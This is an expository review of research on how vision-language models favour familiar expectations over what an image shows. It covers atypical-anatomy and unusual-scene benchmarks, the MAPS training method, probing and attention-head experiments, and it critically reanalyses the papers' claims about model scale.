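About one newborn in every 800 to 2,700 has an extra finger or toe, so rarity doesn't excuse a model that counts five fingers on a six-fingered hand, as it might with the five-legged puma. Researchers have built two benchmarks from rare but real scenes, one with medical images and one with everyday situations. In both, models often give the usual answer when the picture shows something else. Both studies conclude that larger models are no better, but some of their own results contradict this.

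### Unusual anatomy in medical images

Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues (2025), in *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney*, collected 100 images of atypical anatomy and paired each with an image of typical anatomy, using the same question for both. Their benchmark, AdversarialAnatomyBench, has 34 questions and includes X-rays, CT and MRI scans, ultrasound images and photographs. The atypical cases include horseshoe kidney, in which the two kidneys are fused (about one person in 500), and situs inversus, in which the organs mirror their usual arrangement (about one in 10,000).

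The questions ask for plain facts, such as how many fingers or kidneys the image shows, or which side of the body the tip of the heart is on. The researchers removed labels that would reveal the answer. Most of the models accept only flat images, so for scans with many slices, the researchers picked one slice that was enough to answer the question.

Three medical students in their third, fourth and sixth years, with little radiology experience, answered the same questions and averaged 91.2% on typical images and 83.0% on atypical ones. Most of the atypical images therefore contain enough evidence to overcome a trained person's expectations, which a fair test needs according to the odds argument.

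The first version of the study, from December 2025, covered 22 models, and a later revision covered 25. The table shows some of them.

| Model | Typical images | Atypical images | Bias rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.9% | 43.9% | 49.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.0% | 40.0% | 50.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.1% | 39.8% | 48.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 43.9% | 37.0% | 41.2% |
| MedGemma 4B | 69.9% | 33.0% | 44.0% |
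| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.1% | 26.0% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.9% | 25.0% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 87.0% | 18.0% | 76.0% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash scored nearly as high as the students on images of typical anatomy but 58 points below them on atypical images. A test using only typical anatomy would have ranked it above GPT-5.

GPT-5's accuracy fell by 36 percentage points, from 79.9% to 43.9%. Mayer and colleagues also report drops as a percentage of the starting score, and by that measure GPT-5's drop was 45%. The students' accuracy fell by 8.2 points, or 9%. Gemma 3 4B's fell by only 6.9 points, but a small drop is a good result only if the model does well on typical images, and Gemma answered more than half of the typical questions wrongly.

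Most wrong answers described typical anatomy. GPT-5 was wrong on 56.1% of the atypical images and gave the typical answer on 49.1%, so about 88% of its errors were the typical answer. Among the first 22 models, this share ranged from 65% to 95%. The share is high partly because some questions allow only two answers. If the heart can only be on the left or the right, every wrong answer about a reversed heart is the typical one. The counting questions are better evidence because a model can miscount in many ways. The models answered "two" 95% of the time for fused kidneys and "five" 80% of the time for hands or feet with extra digits.

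MedGemma 4B, a version of Gemma 3 4B that Google adapted for medicine, scored 26 points higher than the original on typical images but 4 points lower on atypical ones. The medical training seems to have taught it what bodies usually look like.

The benchmark is small for the number of conditions it covers. GPT-5 got every atypical image wrong for 16 of the 34 questions, but 15 of the questions have only one atypical image each, so a score of zero there means a single mistake. A few questions also have a large effect on the average. One about whether the lungs are ventilated has 16 atypical images, and one about fingers and toes has 14. If each question counts equally, GPT-5's gap grows from 36 to 46.3 points.

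The typical and atypical images show different patients, unlike the two images in an edited pair, so some other difference between them could affect the scores. Measures of image quality were similar for the two sets. The researchers also lowered the resolution and contrast of all the images and added noise, and the gap in scores remained. This second check is less convincing than the first, because a model that can't make out a degraded scan may answer as if the anatomy were typical, which would preserve the gap whatever its original cause.

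### Other evidence of memorised anatomy

*Your other Left!* (2025) tested GPT-4o and three open models on the relative positions of organs in medical images. All four failed, and they seemed to rely more on knowledge of anatomy than on the scan. Coloured or lettered markers on the organs helped moderately.

Akash and colleagues (2026), in *Do Medical Vision Models Reason About Anatomy?*, tested image encoders without a language model attached. They trained small networks on one collection of abdominal CT scans to read answers from the encoders' output. Most of the resulting systems scored above 95% on held-out scans from that collection when tested on whether one organ was to the left or right of another. They scored between 49% and 70% on a second collection, where guessing scores 50%. Akash and colleagues conclude that the systems had recalled the standard arrangement of organs instead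 of working out positions from the image.

Another possible explanation is a consistent mistake, such as one caused by a different standard orientation in the second collection. When the same systems had to say whether a slice had been rotated or flipped, some scored as low as 8% on that collection. Guessing would score 20%, so a result this low suggests a consistent mistake. The comparison of kidney sizes avoids this problem because no fixed answer fits every patient. All 13 systems scored close to chance on it in both collections, but a single slice may cut the two kidneys at different levels, so the answers marked correct may be unreliable.

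### Warnings, examples and longer reasoning

Mayer and colleagues warned eight models that the image might contain rare cases or non-standard anatomy. Accuracy on atypical images rose by 5 to 13 points for seven of the models and fell by 6 points for GLM-4.5V. Even the largest gain would leave GPT-5 about 26 points behind the students.

Other prompt changes did no better at closing the gap. The researchers tried nine more wordings on three models, including instructions to describe the image first, to reconsider the answer, and to reason entirely in German in case the prior was tied to English. They also showed the models two solved examples of the same question, one typical and one atypical. When the models could answer "Unsure", they did so for only 2.5% of the atypical images on average, slightly less often than for the typical ones.

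Longer reasoning made little difference on atypical images.

| Reasoning effort | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 42.9% | 42.9% | 28.9% |
| Medium | 43.9% | 40.0% | 26.0% |
| High | 43.0% | 44.0% | 27.0% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's high setting allowed 24 times as many reasoning tokens as its low setting. With 100 images, the margin of error is about four to six points, so the table rules out a large benefit but not a small one. On typical images, GPT-5 improved from 78.9% to 84.9%.

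The bias also appeared when the models didn't have to state a number. For the counting questions, the researchers asked two models to draw a box around every kidney, finger or other part, then counted the boxes. Gemini 2.5 Pro drew the right number of boxes for 83.7% of the typical images and 9.9% of the atypical ones. In 73.6% of the atypical images, it drew the number that would be right for typical anatomy.

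### When the prompt supplies the unusual answer

One experiment raised GPT-5's accuracy on atypical images to 95%. Mayer and colleagues told the model that the image was likely to show atypical anatomy, named a likely answer, and asked for a different one only if the image gave direct evidence for it. The named answer was correct for atypical images but wrong for typical ones, where it was taken from an atypical image with the same question. For example, the prompt for an ordinary kidney scan might name one kidney as the likely answer.

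| Model | Atypical, before | Atypical, after | Typical, before | Typical, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 44% | 95% | 80% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40% | 82% | 81% | 43% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 41% | 50% | 67% | 57% |

A program that copied the answer from the prompt would score 100% on the atypical images and 0% on the typical ones, so the gain on atypical images is not evidence that the models recognized the anatomy better. GPT-5's accuracy on typical images fell from 80% to 42%, which shows how strongly a false statement in the text can influence a model that usually reads such images correctly. A mistaken referral note might have the same effect in a hospital.

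Mayer and colleagues conclude that the prompt, rather than the visual evidence, largely determines the answers, but their results support a weaker conclusion. The prompts for the two sets of images were nearly the same, so a model that ignored the images would have accepted the suggested answer about equally often in both. GPT-5 accepted it for 95% of the atypical images but for at most 58% of the typical ones, and this difference of at least 37 points must come mainly from the images. The difference was at least 25 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 7 for Llama 4 Maverick. A further test could suggest a wrong unusual answer for the atypical images too, such as seven fingers for a hand with six, so that a model could do well only by reading the image.

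### From recognising anatomy to clinical decisions

In an additional experiment, Mayer and colleagues asked ten models whether they could see anything atypical in each image and, if so, what. Unlike counting kidneys, this requires a decision and an explanation. Most of the models answered "yes" for most of the typical images as well as most of the atypical ones. Some of the typical images may contain unrelated abnormalities, so some of those answers may have been correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro found something atypical in 99 of the 100 atypical images, but its description matched the relevant condition in only about a third of them, and no other model did better.

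The researchers also wrote two-option clinical questions for 70 of the images. In one, a doctor has called a single resuscitation team for a premature delivery, and the model must decide from an ultrasound whether that is enough. One team is enough for one baby but not for twins or triplets.

On these questions the models did better on the atypical images. GPT-5 scored 88.6% on atypical images and 22.9% on typical ones, Gemini 2.5 Pro 80.0% and 42.9%, and Llama 4 Maverick 77.1% and 20.0%. The models tended to choose the more cautious option, which was right whenever the anatomy was unusual. A program that always chose the more cautious option would average 50% over the two sets, while GPT-5 averaged 56%, Gemini 61% and Llama 49%. If the researchers had used only atypical images, GPT-5 would have seemed to recognise rare conditions well enough to act on them.

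In their review *Artificial Intelligence and Anatomical Variation*, Mahgoub, Singh and colleagues (2026) judge that AdversarialAnatomyBench gives direct evidence of bias from anatomical priors in a curated test but does not prove clinical harm. They also describe networks trained to recognise one particular variant. One that detects an unusual vertebra at the base of the spine in X-rays was right 76.4% of the time. Always reporting the variant would have scored 62% on the same test. Software can therefore learn some variants from labelled examples, but each of these networks works only for the condition it was trained on.

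### Finding each model's own prior

The bias rate relies on all models having the same prior. That is reasonable for questions about fingers, but Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing is Believing*, found that models' priors agreed less than 80% of the time on the questions in earlier tests. For example, the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B gives a high probability to pink when asked the colour of a dolphin without a picture. A picture of a pink dolphin contradicts most models' priors but matches this one's, so a correct answer from this model doesn't show that it used the picture.

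Ma and colleagues also found that models could answer over 15% of the items in existing benchmarks correctly without the image. They suggest that the model may have guessed, may give the unusual answer by default, or may have been helped by a badly written question. For example, "What is unusual about the color of the rose in this image?" implies that the answer isn't red. Guessing alone would get 25% of four-option questions right, so 15% doesn't mean that the questions are especially easy to answer without the image, but these items still inflate scores. If a model scores 60% and 15 of those points come from items it can answer without the image, its accuracy on the remaining items is 45 out of 85, or 53%.

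ViSiP-Bench has 4,500 multiple-choice items in six categories, including physical properties, customs and the uses of objects. Claude Opus 4.7 listed common expectations and wrote scenarios that violate them, such as a perfectly square watermelon and a boy who cracks a walnut with his smartphone. People wrote neutrally worded questions with four options each, and all reviewers had to agree before an item was included.

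The situations in ViSiP-Bench are meant to be possible in the real world, but many of the pictures are not photographs. Some came from the web, and others were generated by AI in the style of photographs, anime, oil paintings or science fiction. The benchmark therefore shares some weaknesses of constructed images, whereas the anatomy benchmark uses images of actual patients.

Each model answers every question twice, with and without the image. The prompt is identical both times and asks for a best guess if the model can't see an image. The answer without the image counts as the model's prior. Three measures compare the two answers:

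- The prior adherence rate is the share of items on which the model keeps its blind answer when it has the image.
- Filtered accuracy is the share of correct answers after removing the items that the model had already answered correctly without the image.
- Visual information gain is the change that the image makes to the log-odds of the correct answer.

If p is the probability of the correct answer with the image and p₀ the probability without it, the gain is

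gain = ln[p / (1 − p)] − ln[p₀ / (1 − p₀)].

Suppose the image raises the probability of "square" for the watermelon from 0.05 to 0.60. The odds rise from 1:19 to 3:2, a factor of 28.5, so the gain is ln 28.5, or about 3.35. The measure also registers evidence too weak to change the answer. A rise from 0.01 to 0.30 gives a gain of about 3.75, although the model may still answer "round". Calculating the gain requires probabilities that the makers of closed models don't provide, so the researchers report it only for open models.

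GPT-5.5 had an adherence rate of 26.01% and a filtered accuracy of 69.94%. If both figures refer to the same items, about 87% of its errors repeated its own blind answer. This is close to GPT-5's 88% on atypical anatomy, although that figure counted errors that matched the answer researchers assumed the model would expect.

### Chain of thought and the MAPS method

Asking for a chain of thought made results on ViSiP-Bench worse. Ma and colleagues take this as confirmation that extended reasoning makes a model rely more on its prior. Tests of other models don't support such a general conclusion. More reasoning barely changed accuracy on atypical anatomy, and thinking modes raised accuracy on altered images in CounterCount and CDH-Bench. One possible reason for the difference is that developers train thinking modes to make long reasoning useful, while a prompt for step-by-step reasoning only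 makes an ordinary model write more before it answers.

The researchers had more success with additional training. Their method, MAPS, has three steps:

1. Ask the model questions without images and select the answers that it gives with high probability. These are its strongest priors.
2. Collect factual descriptions of rare but real exceptions to each of these priors.
3. Train the model briefly on the descriptions.

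If a model predicts with complete confidence that watermelons are round, the descriptions might explain that some farmers grow square ones. The aim is to reduce that confidence without erasing what the model has learned about normal cases.

| Qwen3-VL-8B | Before MAPS | After MAPS |
|---|---|---|
| Prior adherence rate | 42.67% | 35.09% |
| Filtered accuracy | 51.29% | 59.01% |
| Average visual information gain | 10.64 | 18.84 |
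| Items answered correctly without the image | 147 | 154 |
| MMStar, a general test of vision | 70.90% | 69.27% |

The number of items the model answered correctly without the image rose by only seven. It would have risen much more if the model had just learned to expect unusual answers, the shortcut that worked on VQA-CP. A rival method that penalises answers based on priors lowered adherence further, but the number of items answered correctly without the image rose to 385, and the model's score on MMStar fell to 56.18%.

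MAPS also helped six other models, lowering adherence by 3.4 to 8.1 points. But Claude Opus 4.7 wrote both the benchmark's scenarios and at least some of the training descriptions, so the training may have included exceptions similar to those in the test. Results on the anatomy images would show whether the benefit extends to exceptions the training didn't cover.

In the main experiment, the researchers softened priors to which the model gave a probability of at least 0.90. Lowering this threshold to 0.50 improved results on ViSiP-Bench, where adherence fell to 33.09% and filtered accuracy rose to 60.93%, but worsened results on general tests, with MMStar falling to 63.84%. The researchers write that the lower threshold also worsened results on ViSiP-Bench, which contradicts their figures.

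### Whether larger models rely less on their priors

Ma and colleagues' published results show that prior adherence diminishes with scale, although they state that it doesn't. The table gives the average of the six category rates for the smallest and largest model in each open family, with sizes in billions of parameters (B).

| Family | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 | 51.2% (2B) | 23.1% (38B) |
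| InternVL3 | 58.6% (2B) | 32.3% (78B) |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 59.6% (3B) | 33.4% (72B) |
| Qwen3-VL | 55.4% (2B) | 35.8% (8B) |
| Qwen3.5 | 51.6% (2B) | 33.9% (27B) |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 65.5% (0.5B) | 53.8% (72B) |

Adherence falls at every step up in size, in every family and every category. The fall is probably smaller than the table shows, because the category rates don't fit the overall rates for the larger models. GPT-5.5's categories average 19.0%, but its overall rate is 26.01%. Qwen3-VL-8B's categories average 35.8%, and its overall rate is 42.67%. Categories of unequal size can't explain this, since the smallest InternVL3.5's category average nearly matches its overall rate. Still, the overall rates also fall with size in most families. InternVL3.5's overall rate was 51.51% with 2 billion parameters and 47.17% with 8 billion. MAPS lowered the smaller model's rate to 46.91%, about the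 same effect as quadrupling its size.

These figures are compatible with a narrower claim in *Seeing is Believing*, where Ma and colleagues report that the larger open models either override a prior decisively or keep it just as firmly. A larger model may therefore make fewer such mistakes but be more confident in the ones it makes.

Mayer and colleagues examined the effect of scale on the anatomy benchmark in one model family, Qwen3-VL, where it made no visible difference. Accuracy on atypical images was 25.0% with 2 billion parameters and 25.9% with 235 billion, and the bias rate rose from 62.1% to 66.2%. They conclude that scaling doesn't solve the problem, but their results for other families are mixed. Accuracy on atypical images rose from 27% for GPT-5 nano to 31% for GPT-5 mini and 44% for GPT-5, from 18% to 25% to 40% across the three Gemini 2.5 models, and from 29% to 40% between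 the two Llama 4 models. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both scored 26%. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't publish these models' sizes, so the order within each of their families is only a rough guide to scale.

Gemma 3 showed the opposite trend. Its accuracy on atypical images fell from 37% for the 4-billion-parameter model to 24% for the 27-billion-parameter model, while its accuracy on typical images rose from 44% to 68%. The larger model may simply have learned more about typical anatomy. But Alzahrani and colleagues report that Gemma 3 was also the only open model family in CounterCount whose bias rose with size, and the subjects there were familiar animals and objects.

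Both benchmarks include the three smallest versions of Qwen3-VL, so their results can be compared directly. On ViSiP-Bench, average adherence fell from 55.4% to 45.9% to 35.8% as model size increased. On atypical anatomy, the same models scored 25%, 23% and 27%. Since the models are the same, the difference must come from the tests.

Counting may be part of the reason, since 61 of the 100 atypical anatomy items require it. *On the Limits of Scale* (Saxena, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) points out that the developers' own scores for these three models on CountBench, a counting test, fall from 88.4% to 84.9% to 80.5% as size increases. A larger Qwen3-VL might rely less on its prior and still miscount more often. The same explanation could fit Qwen2.5-VL. As its size increased, its bias rate rose in the test by Vo and colleagues, which is mostly counting, while its adherence on ViSiP-Bench fell.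 The explanation doesn't fit CounterCount, where most model families got better at counting with size.

Results on diagrams are also mixed. *Prior Bias in Vision Language Models on UML Diagram Interpretation* (Cheng, Nguyen and Mastropaolo, 2026) tested models on software diagrams with reversed arrows, which might show mammals as a kind of elephant. Larger Qwen3 models read the reversed arrows much better than small ones did, but the smallest InternVL3.5 beat all the larger versions. Cheng and colleagues attribute the InternVL3.5 result to weak visual processing in that family. GPT-5.4 showed no bias on a simple diagram, scoring about 91% whether or not the arrow agreed with common knowledge. It scored 86% when the diagram had a third class and every arrow was reversed.

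None of these comparisons isolates the effect of size. Saxena and colleagues note that models released under one name can differ in image encoder, training data and other features as well as parameter count. They compared models of different sizes within four open families on question types from eight general benchmarks. The smaller model clearly led in 375 of 10,434 comparisons, or 3.6%. Larger models are seldom clearly worse on ordinary tests, but there are enough exceptions that a result from one family, such as Qwen3-VL on anatomy, is not enough to draw conclusions about the others.

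## Experiments on whether priors, perception or reasoning cause the errors

When a model counts four legs on a five-legged puma, the answer alone doesn't show why. The model may have missed the fifth leg. It may have registered the leg but given more weight to the fact that pumas have four. Or it may have described the leg correctly and then drawn a bad inference, such as that the extra limb must be a tail. Researchers have tried to tell these explanations apart by weakening the evidence, by reading and changing the numbers inside the network, and by testing remedies that should work if one explanation is right but not if another is.

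### What each account predicts

| Account | What the network should contain | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Weak perception | Little or no trace of the unusual detail | Larger images, close-ups, a better image encoder |
| Overweighted prior | A clear trace of the detail that has too little effect on the answer | Weakening the prior, or increasing the effect of the image |
| Bad inference | A correct description of the detail, followed by a wrong conclusion | Better reasoning, or a check on each step |

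A high bias rate can result from either weak perception or an overweighted prior. Giving a model human-written descriptions of what is shown can reveal reasoning errors, because the descriptions remove most of the need for perception. In *Black Swan*, LLaVA-Video still scored about 21 points below people when given such descriptions.

### Weighing an image against a passage of text

Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, measured how models combine two conflicting sources. Each of their 2,765 examples has a question, an image that supports one answer and a short passage that supports another. In one example, the image shows a green traffic light and the passage describes red ones. The researchers used six levels of image blur and six levels of text corruption, replacing between none and all of the passage's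 words with random ones, and so had 36 combinations. They tested four small open models.

Blurring the image moved the models towards the passage's answer, and scrambling the passage moved them towards the image's. To predict by how much, the researchers borrowed a rule from studies of how people combine sight with touch or hearing. Let S be the log-odds of the passage's answer, meaning the natural logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of the image's answer. Then

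S = (text weight × text evidence) + (image weight × image evidence) + prior.

The prior is the log-odds when the model receives only the question. The evidence from a source is how much the log-odds change when the model receives that source alone. These three values are measured directly, so only the two weights need fitting. If both weights are 1, each source counts as much in combination as it does alone.

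Barua and colleagues fitted the weights on the 11 combinations in which at most one source was degraded. They then used those weights to predict the models' preferences on new examples from the other 25, in which both sources were degraded. The weighted rule accounted for 80–86% of the variation in three models' preferences and 69% in Gemma 3's. Fixing both weights at 1 lowered the figure by 14 to 32 points, and a rule that follows the stronger source did worse than the weighted rule by 22 to 35 points. The fitted weights worked almost as well when the researchers blacked out pixels instead of blurring the images and made the passages vaguer instead of scrambling them.

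The rule explains how a model can follow the text while giving more weight to the image. On photographs of real-world scenes, Qwen3.5-4B gave text evidence only 0.675 times the weight of image evidence. But the text evidence was on average 2.88 times as strong, because a passage states its answer outright and a picture needs interpreting. For the traffic light, suppose that the image weight is 1, the image evidence is −1 (in favour of green) and the prior is 0. Then

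S = 0.675 × 2.88 − 1 × 1 ≈ 0.94,

and the model gives "red" a probability of 72%. If scrambled words reduce the text evidence to 1.2, S falls to −0.19 and the probability of "red" to 45%. The model has changed its answer without changing its weights. Strong text evidence may also be why GPT-5 so often accepted an unusual answer that the prompt suggested in the anatomy tests.

With no passage, the rule becomes S = (image weight × image evidence) + prior. Suppose a model's prior odds are 99 to 1 that a banana is yellow, which puts the prior at about 4.6. Image evidence of 6 for black overcomes this prior at full weight. Evidence of 3 at full weight does not, and neither does evidence of 6 at half weight. Both failures produce the same wrong answer, but the first comes from weak perception and the second from underusing evidence the network encoded.

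The study can't separate them either, because it calculates image evidence from the model's own answers to the image alone. If a model registers a black banana but fails to use that information, the failure shows up as weak image evidence. Barua and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not vary the priors independently. When they let the weight on the prior vary, it came out close to 1 for three models and between 0.53 and 0.66 for Qwen3.5. This is evidence against a general tendency to overweight priors, but they took their images from ordinary benchmarks and did not choose them to contradict strong expectations.

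### Looking for the right answer inside the network

A language model processes its input in a series of layers, each of which outputs a list of numbers for every image patch and word. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a fact, such as the colour of a banana, from those numbers. If the probe succeeds even when the model answers wrongly, the image encoder must have captured the colour.

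Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, used probes on ten open models of about 7 to 72 billion parameters. They tested 493 recoloured objects, such as a blue banana, from the dataset introduced in *Pixels Versus Priors* (2025). A tenth of the way through each network, the probes already distinguished the colours with scores above 0.86, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probes were almost equally confident whether the model went on to favour "blue" or "yellow". This is good evidence against weak perception as the cause of the errors, at least for plain colours.

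The researchers also copied activations from a run with a normal yellow banana into a run with a blue one. Replacing the activations for the whole input at one layer changed 60–84% of the answers from the visible colour to the usual one. Replacing them only at the last position changed at most 1%, which suggests that the colour information is spread over many image patches. The experiment shows that this information affects the answer, but not that a prior caused the original errors, because the copied activations came from a picture of a banana that really was yellow.

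Evidence on counting is more mixed. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL on Vo and colleagues' pictures of altered animals and other subjects. For errors in which the model gave the usual number, they checked whether a reliable probe had given the true count a probability above 50% at some earlier layer. The probe had done so in 49.8% of these errors for the 3-billion-parameter model and 62.5% for the 7-billion-parameter model. In the remaining errors, the true count was never that clearly readable, so weak perception could explain many of them.

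The team then took pairs of normal and altered pictures and copied the activations at the last position from the altered run into the normal one. In the smaller model, this had little effect in the early and middle layers, but the effect rose sharply at one late layer and reached 0.30 in log-odds at the final layer. Copying at the final layer reproduces the model's output for the altered picture, so 0.30 is the full average effect of altering the picture. It multiplies the odds of the true count against the usual one by only about 1.35. Very little of the information about the extra leg reached the answer, even where a probe could read it.

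Finding the right answer in a model's internal layers doesn't always show that the model registered the picture correctly. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) also finds true counts inside models that state wrong ones, but warns that classifiers trained to detect a model's errors may only be detecting crowded scenes. A similar problem affects *Encoded but Disconnected* (Zhang, 2026), which studied yes/no questions about whether an object is in a picture. In 68–91% of the errors by three open models, at least one middle layer favoured the right answer. But while the middle layers favoured "yes" 95–100% of the time when a model had wrongly answered "no", they favoured "no" less than 5% of the time when it had wrongly answered "yes". The middle layers may therefore lean towards "yes" whatever the picture shows.

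That would also explain why Zhang could hardly ever change an answer by copying in numbers from another picture at those layers. The method may be partly responsible too, because Zhang replaced the numbers at one position at a time, which had almost no effect in the blue banana experiment either.

### Changing the attention heads

Each layer contains several attention heads, each with its own set of attention weights. Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, looked for the heads that decide between the picture and general knowledge. They tested five open models of 3 to 10 billion parameters in four steps:

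1. Show the model a recoloured object, such as a blue strawberry, and ask in separate runs what colour it is here and what colour it usually is.
2. Keep only the pictures for which the model answers both questions correctly.
3. Copy the output of each head from one run into the other and measure how far this moves the answer.
4. Switch off the heads that moved it most and count how many answers flip to the other colour.

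The researchers switched off less than 5% of the heads. This flipped 68–96% of the answers about the usual colour to the visible one, but only 0.8–7.5% of the answers about the visible colour. They conclude that these models report what is in the picture by default, and need a few extra components to report what they have learned. When they repeated the experiment with the strange scenes from WHOOPS!, 38–59% of the knowledge-based answers and 4–14% of the visual ones flipped. Only 17 to 33 pictures per model met the conditions for that test.

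The common error in this experiment is the opposite of the one with the puma. When asked for the usual colour of a recoloured object, the models were right only 17.7–55.7% of the time, mostly because they named the colour in the picture. The two runs differ only in the question, so the heads may just respond to the instruction in the word "usually" rather than settle a conflict. The researchers kept only pictures that the model had answered correctly, so the results don't show that switching off these heads would correct a wrong answer.

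An earlier study, *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), adjusted the heads instead of switching them off. The model had to complete a sentence about a WHOOPS! picture. For a picture of a wolf howling at the sun, the sentence was "The wolf is howling at the". Without the picture, LLaVA-NeXT gave "moon" a probability of 78%. With it, "moon" fell to 17% and "sun" rose to 26%.

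The researchers picked the 20 heads that most favoured the usual word and the 20 that most favoured the pictured one, then increased the first group's attention to the text and reduced the second group's attention to the image. The share of usual completions rose from 27% to 74% in LLaVA-NeXT and from 18% to 83% in Gemma 3. Adjusting 100 random heads had little effect. Reducing the second group's attention to the image didn't affect accuracy on ordinary questions about objects, so these heads seem to matter mainly when the picture and general knowledge disagree.

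Correcting errors on atypical scenes requires pushing models in the opposite direction, towards the image, and this has much smaller effects. The reverse adjustment lowered LLaVA-NeXT's rate of usual completions only from 27% to 16%. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues added a correction to three models' internal numbers to push them towards the visible colour, which raised accuracy by at most 3.8 points from a starting level of 84–88%. In CounterCount, Alzahrani and colleagues made 14 open models attend more to the parts they had to count. Accuracy on altered images rose by an average of 3.3 points, even with the best of 12 settings chosen for each model. If the models had all the information they needed and only gave it too little weight, one would expect larger gains, although these methods may be too crude to use that information well.

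### Editing the detail that an answer depends on

*VFaith* (Yu, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler method that also works on closed models. It starts with reasoning questions from two existing benchmarks. One model marks the visual details that led to each answer, and another suggests a change to one of those details that would make a different option correct. An image generator then makes the edit, and people check the results. The dataset has 664 pairs of images in five categories, with one question per pair.

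| Model | All questions, original | All questions, edited | Change, everyday common sense | Change, text in the image | Perception questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.0% | 82.8% | −13.0 | +2.9 | 41.8% |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 75.6% | −10.1 | +1.5 | 36.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 75.6% | 72.9% | −9.9 | +8.8 | 37.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 77.0% | 69.9% | −10.5 | +5.9 | 25.3% |
| InternVL3-78B | 78.3% | 60.4% | −22.3 | −1.5 | 46.2% |

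Most of these models lost only a few points overall, so they usually did use the edited detail. They lost much more on questions about everyday common sense, and most of them gained on questions about text in the image. Barua's rule would predict this pattern if a printed label is stronger evidence than a changed object, or if priors are stronger for everyday scenes, but the scores can't distinguish between these two explanations.

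When one of the large models was right about the original image and wrong about the edited one, it repeated its original answer in 73–88% of cases. Yu and colleagues suggest that the models may have memorised published questions or may rely on familiar patterns. But a model could also have missed the edit or relied on the rest of the picture. In one image, for example, the researchers replaced the statue of Christ the Redeemer with the Statue of Liberty but left the rest of the scene unchanged, so the hills and the bay still suggest Rio de Janeiro.

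The last column comes from 91 separate questions in which the model picks the correct description of an edited detail. The researchers take the low scores as a sign of poor perception. But Gemini answered 83% of the edited reasoning questions correctly, and it can't have missed most of the edits, because the right answers depend on them. The perception questions are probably hard for another reason, perhaps because their options mix descriptions of the image before and after the edit.

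Zhou and colleagues blurred the images in twelve benchmarks step by step until object outlines disappeared. On RePOPE, which asks whether an object is present, about half of the answers never changed, and more than 90% of those were correct. Like the blind tests, this result doesn't show that the models ignored the detail when they had it.

### Remedies as evidence

If weak perception is the main cause, a close-up of the unusual detail should fix most of the errors. Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing What Is Actually There*, gave models crops, enlarged views and outlines of the relevant part of altered images. Without this help, GPT-5 scored 78.3% on the original images and 46.7% on the altered ones, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 70.7% and 46.6%. The prompts stated the usual fact before the question, which made the test harder than an ordinary one. Crops and enlarged views helped both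 models, but several open models gained little or did worse.

Cropping an image enlarges a detail but also removes the surroundings that suggest the usual answer, so higher accuracy after cropping doesn't prove that the model had trouble seeing the detail. Alzahrani and colleagues separated the two effects by blurring everything except the parts to be counted. Average accuracy on altered images rose by 4.3 points. Since the parts were no clearer than before, the gain must come from making the animal or object harder to recognise. Replacing a name such as "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the model seems to get the usual number from recognising the subject in the picture, not from reading its name.

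The strongest evidence for an overweighted prior comes from training a model on text alone. In *Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes*, Ling, Li and colleagues (2026) kept Qwen3-VL-8B's image encoder fixed and trained the model on written questions about scenes that break common expectations, using chains of thought that followed the stated facts. On three sets of images that defy common sense, including CDH-Bench, average accuracy rose from 66.8% to 80.4%, and the share of answers that matched the common expectation fell from 31.5% to 18.2%. Qwen3-VL-32B without this training scored 71.3%.

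The encoder didn't change, so it must already have supplied enough information for those extra correct answers. This agrees with MAPS, which also reduced reliance on priors by training on text. Some of the gain may come from practice with the same question formats rather than from a weaker prior. The training could also have taught the model to expect odd answers, the shortcut that worked on VQA-CP, though the researchers report that the model kept its general abilities.

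Ling and colleagues also argue that perception isn't the bottleneck, because models often find the right answer if they try again. Three models scored 15 to 22 percentage points higher on CDH-Bench when they had eight attempts at each question and needed only one right answer than when they had a single attempt. This is weak evidence when the questions are multiple-choice, because random guessing among four options would produce at least one right answer in eight attempts 90% of the time.

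One of their examples shows how hard it can be to tell these explanations apart. Given a picture of a chair floating in mid-air, the model usually wrote that the chair was resting on the floor, and answered accordingly. The false description looks like a perception error, and the answer follows correctly from it. But in about one attempt in eight, the same model reported that the legs touched nothing. It had evidently detected the gap at least partly, so the prior probably influenced its description as well as its answer.

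### From colours and counts to explanations of events

The studies disagree less than their titles suggest because they test different things. A colour fills most of an object, and the networks encode it early. It usually appears in their answers too, so errors about colour are mostly failures to use information the network has already encoded. An extra leg or a missing stripe changes less of the image. Some networks encode that change but barely use it, and in other cases nobody has shown that they encode it. For counts, close-ups and a weaker prior are both worth trying, but neither is likely to be enough alone.

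It is less clear how far this applies to the best current models. None of these experiments includes a closed model, because probes and changes to attention heads require access to a network's internal numbers. Most of the networks have between 3 and 12 billion parameters. Larger models seem to do better with colours. In the tests by Nooralahzadeh and colleagues, the share of recoloured objects for which the model favoured the visible colour rose from 58% to 87% between the 8- and 26-billion-parameter versions of InternVL2, and from 75% to 96% between the 7- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2-VL. Newer closed models such as Claude Sonnet 5 still make counting errors, but not necessarily for the same reasons as open models. Close-ups helped GPT-5 but not several open models, which suggests that the causes differ.

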